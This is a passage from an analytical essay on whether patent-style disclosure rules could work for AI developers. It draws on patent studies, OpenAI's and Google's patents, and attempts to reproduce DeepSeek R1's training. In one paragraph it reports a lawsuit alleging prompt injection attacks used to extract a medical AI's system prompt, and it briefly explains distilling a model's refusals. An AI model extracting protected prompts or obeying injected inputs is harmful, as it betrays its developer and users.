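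Freilich's checks make it fairly likely that a poor score reflects a poor experiment, rather than careful work whose details the patent attorney left out. The scores depended on which institution had filed the patent, but not on which law firm had drafted it. When the same people had written both patents and papers, the two scored about the same. Patents on drugs that regulators had approved, which presumably work, scored higher than patents on drugs that never reached the market.

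Freilich's broader conclusion, that most patented inventions probably do not work, goes beyond this evidence because the checklist does not produce a failure rate. The most alarming figure she cites for papers, that 90 per cent of experiments cannot be replicated, comes from preclinical cancer research and may not apply elsewhere.

Her study also tests something different from Ouellette's surveys. A patent might explain clearly how to make a compound but wrongly claim that it shrinks tumours, so a reader could follow the instructions and end up with a useless drug. Similarly, an AI developer could describe a safety test in enough detail for others to repeat it, but the test might still be too small or too badly designed to support the developer's conclusion. A disclosure law would therefore have to cover the quality of tests as well as how fully developers describe them.

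### Prophetic examples

Some experiments described in patents never took place. A chemist who has made a new compound and expects it to slow tumour growth can include an example in the patent application in which mice receive a daily dose and their tumours shrink, even if nobody has given the compound to a mouse. Lawyers call this a prophetic example. The USPTO and the federal courts allow it, and patent doctrine treats it as equivalent to real data. By convention, applicants describe real experiments in the past tense and prophetic ones in the present or future tense, but readers who do not know this can easily miss the difference.

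Freilich, in *The Problem of Fictional Data in Patents*, analysed more than two million American patents and applications in biology and chemistry, and found that at least 17 per cent of the experiments were prophetic, meaning that they had not been carried out. Of the scientific articles she examined that cited prophetic examples, 99 per cent cited them as if they were factual. A patent's technical description is supposed to teach scientists, but those who cited these examples almost always misunderstood them.

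Freilich found little evidence that prophetic examples help inventors who cannot yet afford to run the experiments, even in the situations where the examples should be most useful. She thinks they probably hold back research by discouraging other people from doing the real experiment, which can happen even when the prediction is wrong and even after the patent has expired.

An AI disclosure law could avoid this problem with little extra work by requiring developers to state which tests they have run and which they only plan to run.

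### What changed when patents came out sooner

From the surveys and from Freilich's work, one might conclude that publishing patents achieves very little. Studies of changes in publication suggest otherwise.

Before November 2000, the USPTO kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 introduced publication after 18 months. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to oppose the change, arguing that it would harm inventors. Congress compromised by letting applicants opt out if they did not seek patents abroad.

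About 85 per cent of successful applicants who filed only in the United States between the change and the end of 2005 accepted early publication, though they could have opted out. Small American inventors, whom the opt-out was meant to protect, were no more likely to use it than large companies. Applicants in computing and communications opted out about twice as often as those in chemicals, but large majorities in both groups accepted publication.

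This is good evidence that people who want a patent mostly do not mind publishing early. Like the rest of the patent record, it is much weaker evidence about firms that prefer secrecy. Early publication was also the default, and some applicants may simply have kept it.

Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied how the same reform affected other inventors. Because inventions filed after the reform may differ from those filed before it, they used "twins", pairs of American and European applications for the same invention. The European office had always published at 18 months, so the reform changed the timing only for the American twin.

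In a 2022 working paper, Hegde and colleagues studied 316,563 American applications filed between 1998 and 2003, each with a European twin. After the reform, American patents received 14.7 per cent more citations from later patents in the ten years after publication, and their first few citations arrived at least 25 per cent sooner. Very similar patents became less similar, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that firms were wasting less effort on the same ideas. Firms in fields where the reform had sped up publication the most also increased their research spending. A speed-up of about 16 months was associated with a 4 per cent increase.

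The method assumes that American inventors had not already learned everything from the European twin. Hegde and colleagues tested this by using Japanese twins instead, which most Americans would have found harder to read, and the effect was larger. The effect was smallest for applications that WIPO had already published internationally. Both results support the assumption. A more serious limitation is that a citation shows only that a later applicant or an examiner knew about the patent, not that anyone used it to build something.

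There is some direct evidence that the reform helped people do business. Hegde and Luo (2018) found that it brought forward biomedical licensing deals by about 10 months, with many happening shortly after publication. A company that buys a licence can ask the inventor for whatever the patent leaves out, so a patent can help attract licensees even if it explains the invention poorly.

*Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) studies an older change, the spread of patent libraries across the United States. Before the internet, anyone who wanted to search the full collection of American patents had to go to the patent office near Washington or to one of a few designated libraries. There were 20 of these libraries in 1975, and over the next 22 years the patent office added more until every state had at least one. The paper compares areas around the new patent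 libraries with areas around similar libraries in the same state that held other government documents.

After a patent library opened, patenting within 15 miles rose by 8 to 20 per cent. The effect was much weaker beyond 50 miles and strongest in chemistry, where surveys suggest patents are most informative. Most of the additional patents used technical words that were new to the area but already in use elsewhere in the country, which is consistent with local inventors picking up ideas from the documents.

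Libraries had to apply to join the programme, so librarians who expected a local boom in invention might have been more likely to apply. Furman and colleagues cannot rule this out completely. But patenting rates in the two groups of areas were similar before the libraries opened, and a librarian would have had to predict when the boom would happen and in which technologies. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that people learn from patents, although a count of new patents does not show whether anyone could rebuild the inventions described in earlier ones.

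These studies are compatible with the surveys. An engineer who reads that a rival has put a new coating on a battery electrode learns that the rival thinks the approach is promising. The engineer can then drop a similar project, try a different coating or ask for a licence, even without knowing the temperature at which the rival dries its coating. Premise 1 is about whether the engineer could make the rival's battery, and often the engineer could not. The evidence is much stronger for a weaker premise, that a legal duty can make firms reveal what they are working on and roughly how.

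### When publishing helps the firm that publishes

Boot and Vladimirov (2024) argue in *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy* that disclosure can help both a firm and its competitors. Firms usually argue that disclosure hurts them and helps their competitors.

In their model, two firms sell overlapping products and keep improving them. Both would earn more if they avoided competing directly, for example by specialising in different features. They have no explicit agreement to do this, so each has to guess whether the other is avoiding direct competition. Patent applications make this easier to guess because they reveal what a rival is working on. Since the 1999 reform, even applications that the patent office later rejects have revealed this.

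Boot and Vladimirov tested the model on that reform. Firms more affected by it began to write more about cooperation, relative to competition, in their annual reports, and their markups and profits rose. They also produced many more patents that improved existing technology and relatively fewer that broke with it. Counting words in annual reports is a crude way to measure cooperation, but the index also rose for firms in regions where the US Department of Justice closed its antitrust offices in 2013, as one would expect if it measures cooperation.

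Boot and Vladimirov found that some firms patented less and relied more on trade secrets after the reform. These were firms with moderately promising breakthrough projects, which the model predicts will prefer secrecy. A firm can easily abandon such a project when its existing products are profitable, and staff will not work hard on something they expect the firm to drop. Choosing secrecy means giving up the profits from cooperation, which makes the firm's commitment to the project more believable.

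For AI, this weakens the assumption in Premise 2 that the state has to provide the whole reward. Developers might gain from a disclosure rule that also applied to their rivals. But at least part of that gain would come from weaker competition, which would hurt customers. Legislators would also have to decide whether they want leading AI developers to know more about each other's plans.

### Why patents leave so much out

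Patents are hard to read partly because applicants want broad rights. Masur and Ouellette note that a patent covering only the exact thing the inventor made would be nearly worthless, because competitors could avoid it with a small change. Applicants therefore describe their inventions in abstract language that covers as many variations as possible. Chien gives the example of a patent that calls a slice of bread "a first bread layer having a first perimeter surface coplanar to a contact surface". In 1966 the US Supreme Court complained that lawyers were skilled at drafting claims that "disclose as little useful information as possible" while covering as much as they can. The ruling in *Amgen* discourages overly broad claims but does not require clearer writing.

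Applicants also file early. If two people invent the same thing, the patent normally goes to whoever files first, so waiting until the product works is risky. The application therefore describes what the inventor knew at an early stage, and the inventor has no duty to update it.

Sherkow (2017), in *Patent Law's Reproducibility Paradox*, discusses four best-selling drugs, including the blood thinner Plavix and the cancer drug Avastin. Sherkow argues that in each case the company patented the drug early on data that turned out to be irreproducible, then designed clinical trials around uses that were later withdrawn under scrutiny from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Freilich proposes a system for attaching later findings to a patent, so that readers would learn if the original experiment had failed. An AI disclosure law would need something similar, since developers often learn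 about a model's faults only after they release it.

Examiners do little to correct these problems. Early American examiners could ask for a small-scale model of an invention and obtained one for about half of the patents they issued, but applicants had stopped submitting models by 1880. Examiners today have little time and sometimes limited training, according to Stanford University's *Patent disclosures in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), and they often concentrate on whether an invention is new and non-obvious. Ouellette, who has a doctorate in physics, wrote in IPWatchdog that she would feel comfortable judging how much experimentation was needed for only a tiny number of inventions.

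The burden of proof is also on the examiner, who has to show that a disclosure is inadequate. Chien cites a study in which lack of enablement was the ground examiners used least often to reject applications in bioinformatics, and second least often in data processing. The surveys make it hard to believe that this is because most disclosures are good.

When examiners do object to a disclosure, they usually say that the applicant has claimed more than the evidence covers. *Examining Patent Disclosures* contrasts this with peer review at scientific journals, where reviewers routinely find faults in the evidence itself, such as a flawed method or a mistake in the analysis. An agency that checked AI safety reports only for missing sections would miss such faults, as the patent office does.

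Even an honest and careful applicant cannot write everything down, because some know-how is tacit, meaning that people have it from practice and do not or cannot put it into words. For example, a technician may know from the look of a mixture when to stop heating it, and may never have thought of this as a step in the process.

A chemist who commented on Ouellette's article described how people in the field learn what patents leave out. The chemist said the syntheses in patents were not always reproducible and were very rarely the best available. But once a company had published one, people were more willing to talk about it, so it became much easier to get useful hints at conferences about how the company's chemists had actually done the work.

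Firms also acquire tacit knowledge by hiring people who have it, and the firms in the 1987 survey ranked hiring above patents as a way to learn about technology. Bicron, for example, hired people who had worked on Harshaw's crystals. A disclosure law can punish a developer for withholding a document, but it would be hard to punish one for not writing down what its engineers do by feel.

### Biologic drugs

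Firms choose to keep some know-how secret even though it would be easy enough to write down. They commonly patent a product and keep its manufacturing process as a trade secret, as with biologic drugs.

Living cells produce these drugs, which include the cholesterol-lowering antibodies that Amgen and Sanofi fought over. A company can patent an antibody by giving its amino acid sequence, but it also has to manufacture the antibody in large quantities. It puts the antibody's gene into cells, often ones derived from a Chinese hamster's ovary, and selects a line that produces a lot of the antibody. It then grows those cells in large tanks and purifies the antibody. The cells, nutrients and temperature can affect which sugars the cells attach to the antibody. Those sugars can affect how well the drug works and how a patient's immune system reacts to it.

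The company can leave most of this out of its patent on the antibody. A skilled person who knows the sequence can make a small amount by standard methods, which is normally enough to enable a claim to that antibody. The company may not have designed its factory process when it files the application. It can later keep the whole process secret, or patent a few steps and keep the rest secret.

When the patent on the antibody expires, competitors may make it, but they have neither the original cells nor the process. They have to buy the drug, analyse it, and adjust their own process until the product matches closely enough. The result is called a biosimilar because regulators do not expect an exact copy. In the United States it must be highly similar to the original, with no clinically meaningful differences. Developing a biosimilar usually takes much longer and costs far more than copying a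 simple chemical drug such as aspirin, because a company copying a simple drug can make the identical molecule by any route.

The competitor still learns the antibody's sequence from the patent and does not have to discover which antibody works. Companies have brought many biosimilars to market this way, but they had to reinvent the manufacturing process, even though the original company had met its duty to disclose the antibody. The FDA receives a detailed account of the process when it reviews the original drug, and keeps that account confidential.

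An AI law that covered only the finished model would leave the training process secret in much the same way. Unless the law also gave outsiders access to the weights, they would be worse off than the biosimilar companies, which can at least buy the drug and analyse it.

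## What frontier developers patent and what they keep secret

Much like the makers of biologic drugs, AI developers patent some of what customers can see and keep the process behind it secret. This casts some doubt on Premise 2, that firms accept a duty to disclose because they get something in return. Patent law offers AI developers the same exclusive right as everyone else, but most have chosen not to patent the know-how they value most.

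### How many patents they file

The patent data company IFI CLAIMS counts the AI patent applications that companies file each year. The US figures for 2025 below come from its *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) and from Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate*, which reported the same data.

| Company | US applications for AI patents, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 |
| Google | 671 |
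| Microsoft | 585 |
| OpenAI | 27 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| Alibaba | 4 |
| xAI | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

These counts are probably incomplete because IFI CLAIMS released them in July 2026, when the 18-month rule still kept most applications first filed in 2025 confidential. But the rule applies to every company, so it is unlikely to explain why Google's count is about 25 times OpenAI's.

Size explains some of the difference. Google and Microsoft employ far more people, use AI in far more products, and have patented software for decades. A low patent count also doesn't always mean secrecy. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and papers about how it trained them, so outsiders can learn a good deal about its work without patents.

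### What OpenAI and Anthropic patent

*What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), by the patent consultancy PatentVest, examines all 69 patent families that OpenAI owned in July 2026. A family is a set of filings on the same invention, for example in different countries. OpenAI acquired 20 of the families when it bought two start-ups, the chip designer Rain and the database company Rockset. It filed the other 49 itself, none before mid-2022.

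Most of the 49 patents cover product features, such as ChatGPT's memory, its Canvas editing pane and the storyboard in the video generator Sora. OpenAI applied for the Canvas patent three days before launching the feature. Another patent covers prompt caching, in which the system reuses a model's earlier work on repeated text. Its claims include the automatic 50 per cent discount that customers get for this reuse.

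PatentVest concludes that OpenAI patents what competitors can observe and keeps the rest secret. It overstates the case when it writes that OpenAI has no patent on model architecture, pretraining (the long first stage of training, on a very large dataset) or alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends). Some of the six filings that PatentVest's own table groups as the "model factory" describe training methods.

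The most detailed patent is US12079587B1, *Multi-task automatic speech recognition system* (2024), which covers Whisper, OpenAI's model for transcribing and translating speech. It gives the number of layers, layer width and parameter count for five model sizes, the largest with 1.55 billion parameters. It explains how to convert sound into input for the network and lists many of the training settings. OpenAI also describes how it filtered its training data, which came to 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. For example, it removed transcripts written entirely in capitals, because other speech recognition software had probably produced them.

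This information would be very useful to a skilled person, who would probably even correct an error in one online copy of the patent without help. That copy gives the number of training updates as 220, which would cover less than 500 hours of audio. The intended number must be 2 to the power of 20, or about a million, because OpenAI also writes that training went through the data two to three times.

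But a reader of the patent would not have the recordings used to train Whisper. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, argues that undisclosed training data makes many speech recognition models impossible to reproduce. To build an open rival to Whisper, it collected 3 million hours of audio and text, and it reports competitive results. A capable outside group can therefore build something comparable if it finds its own data. It would not necessarily need the patent, because OpenAI's researchers had published *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) four months before the company applied, and the patent incorporates the whole paper by reference.

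US12073299B2 covers a way of training a model to produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text or code so that software can search them by meaning. According to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Adds to its Small Pool of Patent Filings*, the model trains on pairs of similar items and pairs of dissimilar ones. It learns to give similar items similar numbers. PatentVest adds that OpenAI starts from a model it has already trained to generate text, and compares examples within the same batch to avoid a resource-intensive extra step. Here too the research came out first, as *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presented the method in January 2022, before OpenAI had filed any patents of its own.

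The third example, US12387007B2, covers a tool for removing personal information from text. A large "teacher" model learns distinctions that depend on context, such as between a name in a news story and a name in a medical record. A smaller "student" model then learns to make the same distinctions using less computation. OpenAI has also released Privacy Filter, a small model for the same task whose weights anyone can download.

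OpenAI also has patent filings on other technical work, including Sora's architecture and a way of training agents to use a computer by watching videos. It would be more accurate for PatentVest to say that none of the patents describes how OpenAI trains the large language models behind ChatGPT. One filing covers a separate model that flags violent or sexual text, and a patent covers checking users' custom assistants against OpenAI's policies, but the filings don't describe the training that makes ChatGPT refuse, for example, to help make a poison.

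The patents that mention this kind of training describe it vaguely. *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents*, a 2024 post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, quotes a claim to a method of generating and editing text. One step is "aligning the language model based on the output text using machine learning". The rest of the claim explains this only as repeated training on measures of the results and on data such as labelled examples or demonstrations. According to the post, the descriptions in OpenAI's patents also cover architecture and training only broadly. In *Ex parte Allen*, the applicants lost their claim over a similarly loose reference to machine learning, but there the missing detail was the inventive step.

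Anthropic patents even less. PatentVest reports that Anthropic owns about 17 patent families, but that most came from IBM and Anthropic appears to have filed only one itself. That one covers an agent that operates software through the screen, and Anthropic launched such a feature seven months after the filing. IFI CLAIMS's figure of seven applications in 2025 is hard to reconcile with this, although one family can include several applications, and PatentVest and IFI CLAIMS may treat acquired patents differently.

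Neither analysis can rule out that OpenAI or Anthropic has filed dozens of applications on training methods since early 2025, because outsiders would not know about them yet. PatentVest worked mainly from the descriptions rather than the claims, so its account is a better guide to what OpenAI has disclosed than to what OpenAI could stop others from doing.

The dates matter for Premise 2 because OpenAI's researchers published both the Whisper and the embeddings methods before the company applied for patents on them. The prospect of a patent was therefore probably not what led them to publish, though the American grace period may have made it easier to publish first and decide about patents later. According to PatentVest, OpenAI also published but did not patent its work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The company evidently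 had other reasons to publish, perhaps including recruiting researchers who want credit for their work.

### Google's transformer patent

Google's patent on the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, is a better example of the patent bargain working. Google received the first American patent on it, US 10,452,978, on 22 October 2019 (Patent Leaderboard, *Ashish Teku Vaswani*). It obtained a second, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), as a continuation, which means that it has new claims but the same description. The description is detailed enough for a programmer to follow.

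Its central idea is an operation called attention. Suppose a network is translating a sentence about a cat on a mat and reaches the word "it". To translate "it" correctly, the network has to work out which earlier word it refers to. Older designs processed a sentence one word at a time and had trouble connecting words that were far apart. A transformer compares the words directly, as follows:

1. It represents each word as a list of numbers, and adds further numbers that encode the word's position. The patent gives a formula for these, made of sines and cosines.
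2. It multiplies each word's numbers by three matrices that it learned in training. This produces three new lists for each word, called the query, the key and the value.
3. To process "it", it scores every word by multiplying the query for "it" with that word's key, number by number, and adding up the results. It then divides each score by the square root of the length of the lists.
4. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.
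5. The new representation of "it" is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

For all the words at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V and with lists of length d, this is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

If "cat" and "mat" were the only candidates and had scaled scores of 2 and 0, softmax would give them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The network would then treat "it" as mostly about the cat. In practice, the network runs several such comparisons in parallel, each with its own matrices, and passes the results through many layers.

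The inventors also explain how to arrange the layers and how to stop the network from looking ahead at later words in its output. They write much less about training. They say the reader can use a "conventional machine learning training technique" with a standard optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers, and add well-known methods to reduce overfitting. They do not specify a dataset, the number of layers, the learning rate or the hardware.

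A skilled person in 2018 could probably still have built a working translation system from the transformer patent. Collections of translated sentences were publicly available, and choosing the number of layers would have taken only routine trial and error. The claims also don't require any particular accuracy. The lack of such a requirement helped the applicant in *Ex parte Husain*, who had left much of the training to common knowledge. So the patent does roughly what Premise 1 requires for the machine Google had invented by 2017.

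For someone who wants to build a present-day frontier model, it supplies only a small part of the recipe.

| Ingredient | What the transformer patent provides | What the reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A full account of attention and of how the layers fit together | Later changes to the design, and the number and size of the layers |
| Data | Examples of tasks, such as translation and summarising | A vast collection of text and code, and the rules for filtering and mixing it |
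| Scale | Nothing on how large to make the network | The best size for a given amount of compute, and settings that keep a large training run stable |
| Post-training (training after the main run) | Nothing | The examples, ratings and practice tasks that teach a model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests |
| Infrastructure | A sentence on training several copies of the network in parallel | Software that coordinates thousands of chips and recovers when some of them fail |

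This is not a fault in the patent, because Google had to explain only what it claimed when it filed, and much of the rest of the table came later. The architecture has also changed. The patent mainly describes a network with one part that reads the input and another, the decoder, that writes the output, whereas most chat models now have only a decoder. *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Goodrich and colleagues, 2020), a separate Google application, covers that version. The same seven inventors received a patent in May 2025 (Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025).

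Most people did not learn about transformers from the patent. Google first applied for it on 23 May 2017, and about three weeks later its researchers released a paper that included the layer counts, data and training schedule missing from the patent. The application did not become public until 29 November 2018, according to the Canadian register entry for Google (2023). This fits Rantanen's argument that patents encourage inventors to share information elsewhere, since Google had secured its filing date before the paper came out. But AI researchers routinely published their work in 2017, and Google's researchers might well have released the paper without a patent.

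### Why developers choose secrecy

In the post on Written Description, the law professor says the main reason to keep AI technology secret is that it is easy to do. Wright, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, adds that secrecy requires no application or waiting period, whereas the patent process often outlasts the commercial life of the technology.

A patent on a training method would also be very hard to enforce, so the developer would be publishing its method in exchange for a right it could rarely use. Suppose a developer patents a way of writing practice requests that teaches a model to refuse more reliably, and a rival reads the patent and uses the method on its own computers. Outsiders can see only that the rival's model refuses more reliably, which the rival might have achieved in some other way, and the developer needs some evidence of infringement before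 it can sue. Written Description credits the lawyer Ken Corsello with the general point that if information is hard enough to discover to qualify as a trade secret, infringement of a patent on it will probably be hard to detect too.

The ease of detecting copying best explains the pattern in OpenAI's portfolio, since anyone who opens a rival's app can see whether it has copied an editing pane. OpenAI also seems to want patents that it can use. IPKat found that OpenAI had obtained some of them within nine or ten months, instead of the more usual three to five years, by filing directly in the United States and giving up some of the patent term. However, OpenAI had not sued anyone for patent infringement by July 2026, and PatentVest thinks the company holds its patents mainly to deter lawsuits.

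Another common explanation is that AI inventions may not be eligible for patents. American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, and they often treat software and mathematics as abstract. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the appeal court for patent cases rejected patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and television broadcasts. According to Wright, a claim has to improve how the AI itself works, and applying machine learning to a new field is not enough.

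The USPTO has since become more receptive to patents on training methods. In *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025), a panel that included the office's director reversed a finding that a Google DeepMind application was ineligible. The application was for a method of training a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones. The office then made the decision binding on its examiners and judges, but it does not bind the courts. A developer in 2026 can therefore be more confident of obtaining a patent on a training method than of defending it in court.

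Even so, eligibility is a weaker reason for secrecy than it appears. Patents are hardest to get for applying familiar machine learning to a new subject. A better way of training a model is among the inventions most likely to qualify, because it improves machine learning itself. Google has patented the most important architecture in the field, although Wright describes training data, model architecture and tuning methods as largely unpatentable.

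American patent law requires a human inventor, but Written Description points out that trade secret law does not. If an AI system devises a training method with no real human contribution, the developer can keep the method secret but cannot patent it. Developers increasingly use their own models for research, so this limit could eventually apply to much of what they discover.

Lawyers also cite the publication of patent applications after 18 months as a reason to avoid patents in such a fast-moving field. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones, using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If competitors catch up that quickly,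 even a patent granted in nine months will often come too late to be useful.

But the same figure makes publication look less harmful to the developer. By the time an application was published, competitors would usually have had an equally good model for more than a year. They might have reached that level by other means, though, and a developer whose lead depends on many small tricks could still lose something by publishing them. A developer that files only in the United States can also delay publication until the patent issues. The 18-month rule is therefore a weak reason for secrecy on its own, and it matters mainly because the developer would get so little in return for publishing.

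Premise 2 therefore holds fairly well for product features but badly for training recipes. Developers can already apply for ordinary patents on their training methods and mostly don't, so a government could not fix this by offering such patents in exchange for disclosure. A stronger exclusive right might persuade more of them to disclose. But if one developer found a much better way to make models refuse harmful requests, that right would let it stop other developers from using a safety method that the public would want them all to use.

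### How secrets get out

Secrecy offers limited protection because employees who leave take what they know with them. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports lawyers' view that companies are suing competitors and former employees because competition for AI engineers is fierce and AI technology lacks other protection. In September 2025, for example, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI's staff to obtain source code and other secrets.

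These suits offer limited protection because a court can order an engineer to return copied files but cannot make the engineer forget that a certain mixture of data worked badly. Suing is also risky because, as Wright notes, the exchange of evidence before trial may expose the information the company is trying to protect.

Users can sometimes extract a developer's secrets from its product. OpenEvidence, which has an AI system for doctors, regards its system prompt as a "crown jewel" trade secret. According to Written Description, it sued two companies, Pathway Medical and Doximity, over alleged "prompt injection attacks", which are inputs written to make a model do something its developer did not intend. Doximity then bought Pathway, and by late October 2025 the case was continuing against Doximity alone.

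Such cases may depend on whether the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Written Description argues that a firm may not have done so if anyone can extract the information from the model with simple prompts. But courts give considerable weight to precautions such as passwords and terms of use, so an AI developer could keep legal protection for instructions that a determined user can obtain.

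A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without learning how its developer trained it. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. It could copy the refusals without the original training examples by sending a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, though the resulting model might be less reliable on unusual requests. The developer can forbid distillation in its terms of use, but it then has to detect it among ordinary traffic.

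Finally, competitors can discover the same method independently and may patent it. American law gives a defence to a developer that was already using the method commercially, but only if it started at least a year before the competitor filed or published. The three-month gap between the best open-weight and closed models suggests that independent discovery, distillation and staff movements together shorten a developer's lead quickly, although we can't tell from the gap how much each contributes.

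A patent would protect a developer even if someone else discovered the same method independently or its staff left, so the risk of leaks is a reason to patent. But infringement would still be hard to detect, and a developer that releases a better model every few months may not need any one secret to last much longer than that.

The leaks also weaken developers' case against disclosure laws, at least for older models, because publishing a method that competitors already know does little commercial harm. Leaks are no substitute for publication, however. An engineer who changes jobs brings know-how to another developer, and a company that distils a model learns how to imitate it, but regulators and the public learn nothing from either about how the developer trained the model or tested its safety.

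### The AI patent commons

In April 2026 a group of companies agreed to share some of their AI patents through a new body, the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL). *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the biotechnology company Genentech founded SAIL, which began with nine members. Each member gets a licence to the others' patents for use in foundation models and the software that supports them, including software for training. Members pay an annual fee of $25,000 and no royalties.

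IBM holds about 60 per cent of the patents likely to qualify, Microsoft about 32 per cent and Anthropic 0.3 per cent. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI had not joined when Scherer wrote. Anthropic gives up little by joining and reduces the risk of a lawsuit from some much larger patent owners.

The licence does not cover hardware, user interfaces, applications or versions of a model for a specific field. Members can therefore still enforce patents against each other on products built on the models, where OpenAI's own filings are concentrated, but not on the models themselves. The founders are unlikely to have agreed to this if they expected patents on model training to keep competitors out, even if some of them value protection from lawsuits more than the right to sue. Linda Biel, managing director of Jamster Capital, the firm that manages SAIL, told Scherer that the aim is to spend less on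 legal disputes and more on innovation. The licence covers only patents, most of which anyone can already read, so members can still keep their training recipes secret from one another.

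## Whether a trained model can be fully described

A law requiring developers to publish what they now keep secret will achieve little if they cannot put it into a form others can use. Premise 3 depends on their ability to do this, which varies between the training recipe, the weights and the learned mechanisms.

### The training recipe

DeepSeek's R1 gives a good idea of how much a published recipe leaves out. R1 is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights, along with a paper that explained the training roughly as follows:

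1. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model it had already trained on a very large body of text, and trained it further on a few thousand long worked answers.
2. It then used reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding many times over, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely.
3. DeepSeek used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 worked answers, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, and trained V3-Base again on the whole set.
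4. It finished with another round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

The formula at the centre of this is short. If the model makes several attempts at a problem and attempt i scores rᵢ, training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt in proportion to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean score) / (standard deviation of the scores)

Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives about +1.73 for each right attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one. Any competent machine learning engineer could program this calculation.

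DeepSeek released R1's weights, but not the problems, worked answers or code used to train it. Within days Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project called Open-R1 to recreate the missing pieces. Its engineers did not know how DeepSeek had chosen its data, which settings suited models of different sizes, or how to trade off data against compute. They used R1 to generate new worked answers, and by May 2025 they had published 350,000 of these, along with a small model trained on them that reasoned about as well as one of DeepSeek's own small models. This was only the first of three planned stages, and probably the easiest, because the engineers could use the public weights to generate the answers. To repeat the reinforcement learning, the project also needed its own collection of problems.

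A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried the reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model for which DeepSeek had reported a score of 47 per cent on a mathematics competition. Their first attempt with the published method scored 30 per cent. They reached 50 per cent after several changes, which they published with their code and data in March 2025 under the name DAPO. One change was to filter out problems that the model got right on all 16 attempts, because every score then equals the mean and, under the formula, the model learns nothing from them.

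The DAPO team needed about two months, and it knew what score to aim for. A patent office might well treat that much work as routine adjustment. So the R1 paper probably disclosed enough for skilled people to get similar results with a similar method, but not enough for them to repeat what DeepSeek had done.

DeepSeek disclosed more in the revised version of the paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. In response to the referees, it added details about the training data and about safety. It also reported that training R1 from V3-Base had taken about 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The referees had more leverage than readers of the original paper because they could recommend against publication. This gives some support to Premise 4, since DeepSeek disclosed more once somebody was checking.

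Ai2 disclosed much more about Olmo 3, a family of language models it released in November 2025. It published the code, the training data, including the data for later training stages, and copies of the weights saved during training. An outsider with enough chips can rerun the whole process or change one step to see what difference it makes. Ai2 is a non-profit with no commercial lead to protect, and the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than many leading models. Even so, the release shows that developers who withhold their data and code seldom do so because disclosure is impossible.

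Tacit knowledge is harder to pass on. In 2022 Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. When training became unstable, the engineers went back to an earlier copy of the weights and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Someone reading the logbook can learn what the engineers decided, but cannot fully learn from it how to notice in time that a run is going wrong.

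Even a complete training recipe would not normally reproduce the same weights. Training starts from random numbers and takes the data in a random order. A developer can keep both the same from run to run, but computers also round numbers, so the order in which thousands of chips add up their results can slightly change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such differences can grow over a long training run.

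Models whose training differs only in random choices may score alike on ordinary tests and still differ in ways that matter. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT on the same task, changing only those choices. All the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. But their scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on sentences that tested whether they would avoid wrongly inferring "the lawyer visited the doctor" from "the doctor visited the lawyer".

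This variation matters little for patents, because a rebuilt invention only has to do what the patent claims, much as a biosimilar need not be an exact copy of the original drug. It is more of a problem for safety. If an outsider follows a published recipe and the rebuilt model refuses requests for a poison even when the user disguises them as fiction, that is evidence that the recipe tends to work, but the developer's own model could still fail the same test. BERT is small and old, and current models may vary less, but anyone who wants to know how a particular model behaves has to test that model.

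### AI agents as skilled readers

Much of the work of rebuilding a model is programming, and AI agents now do a great deal of programming. If the skilled person has such agents, a less detailed disclosure might be enough for them to rebuild the model.

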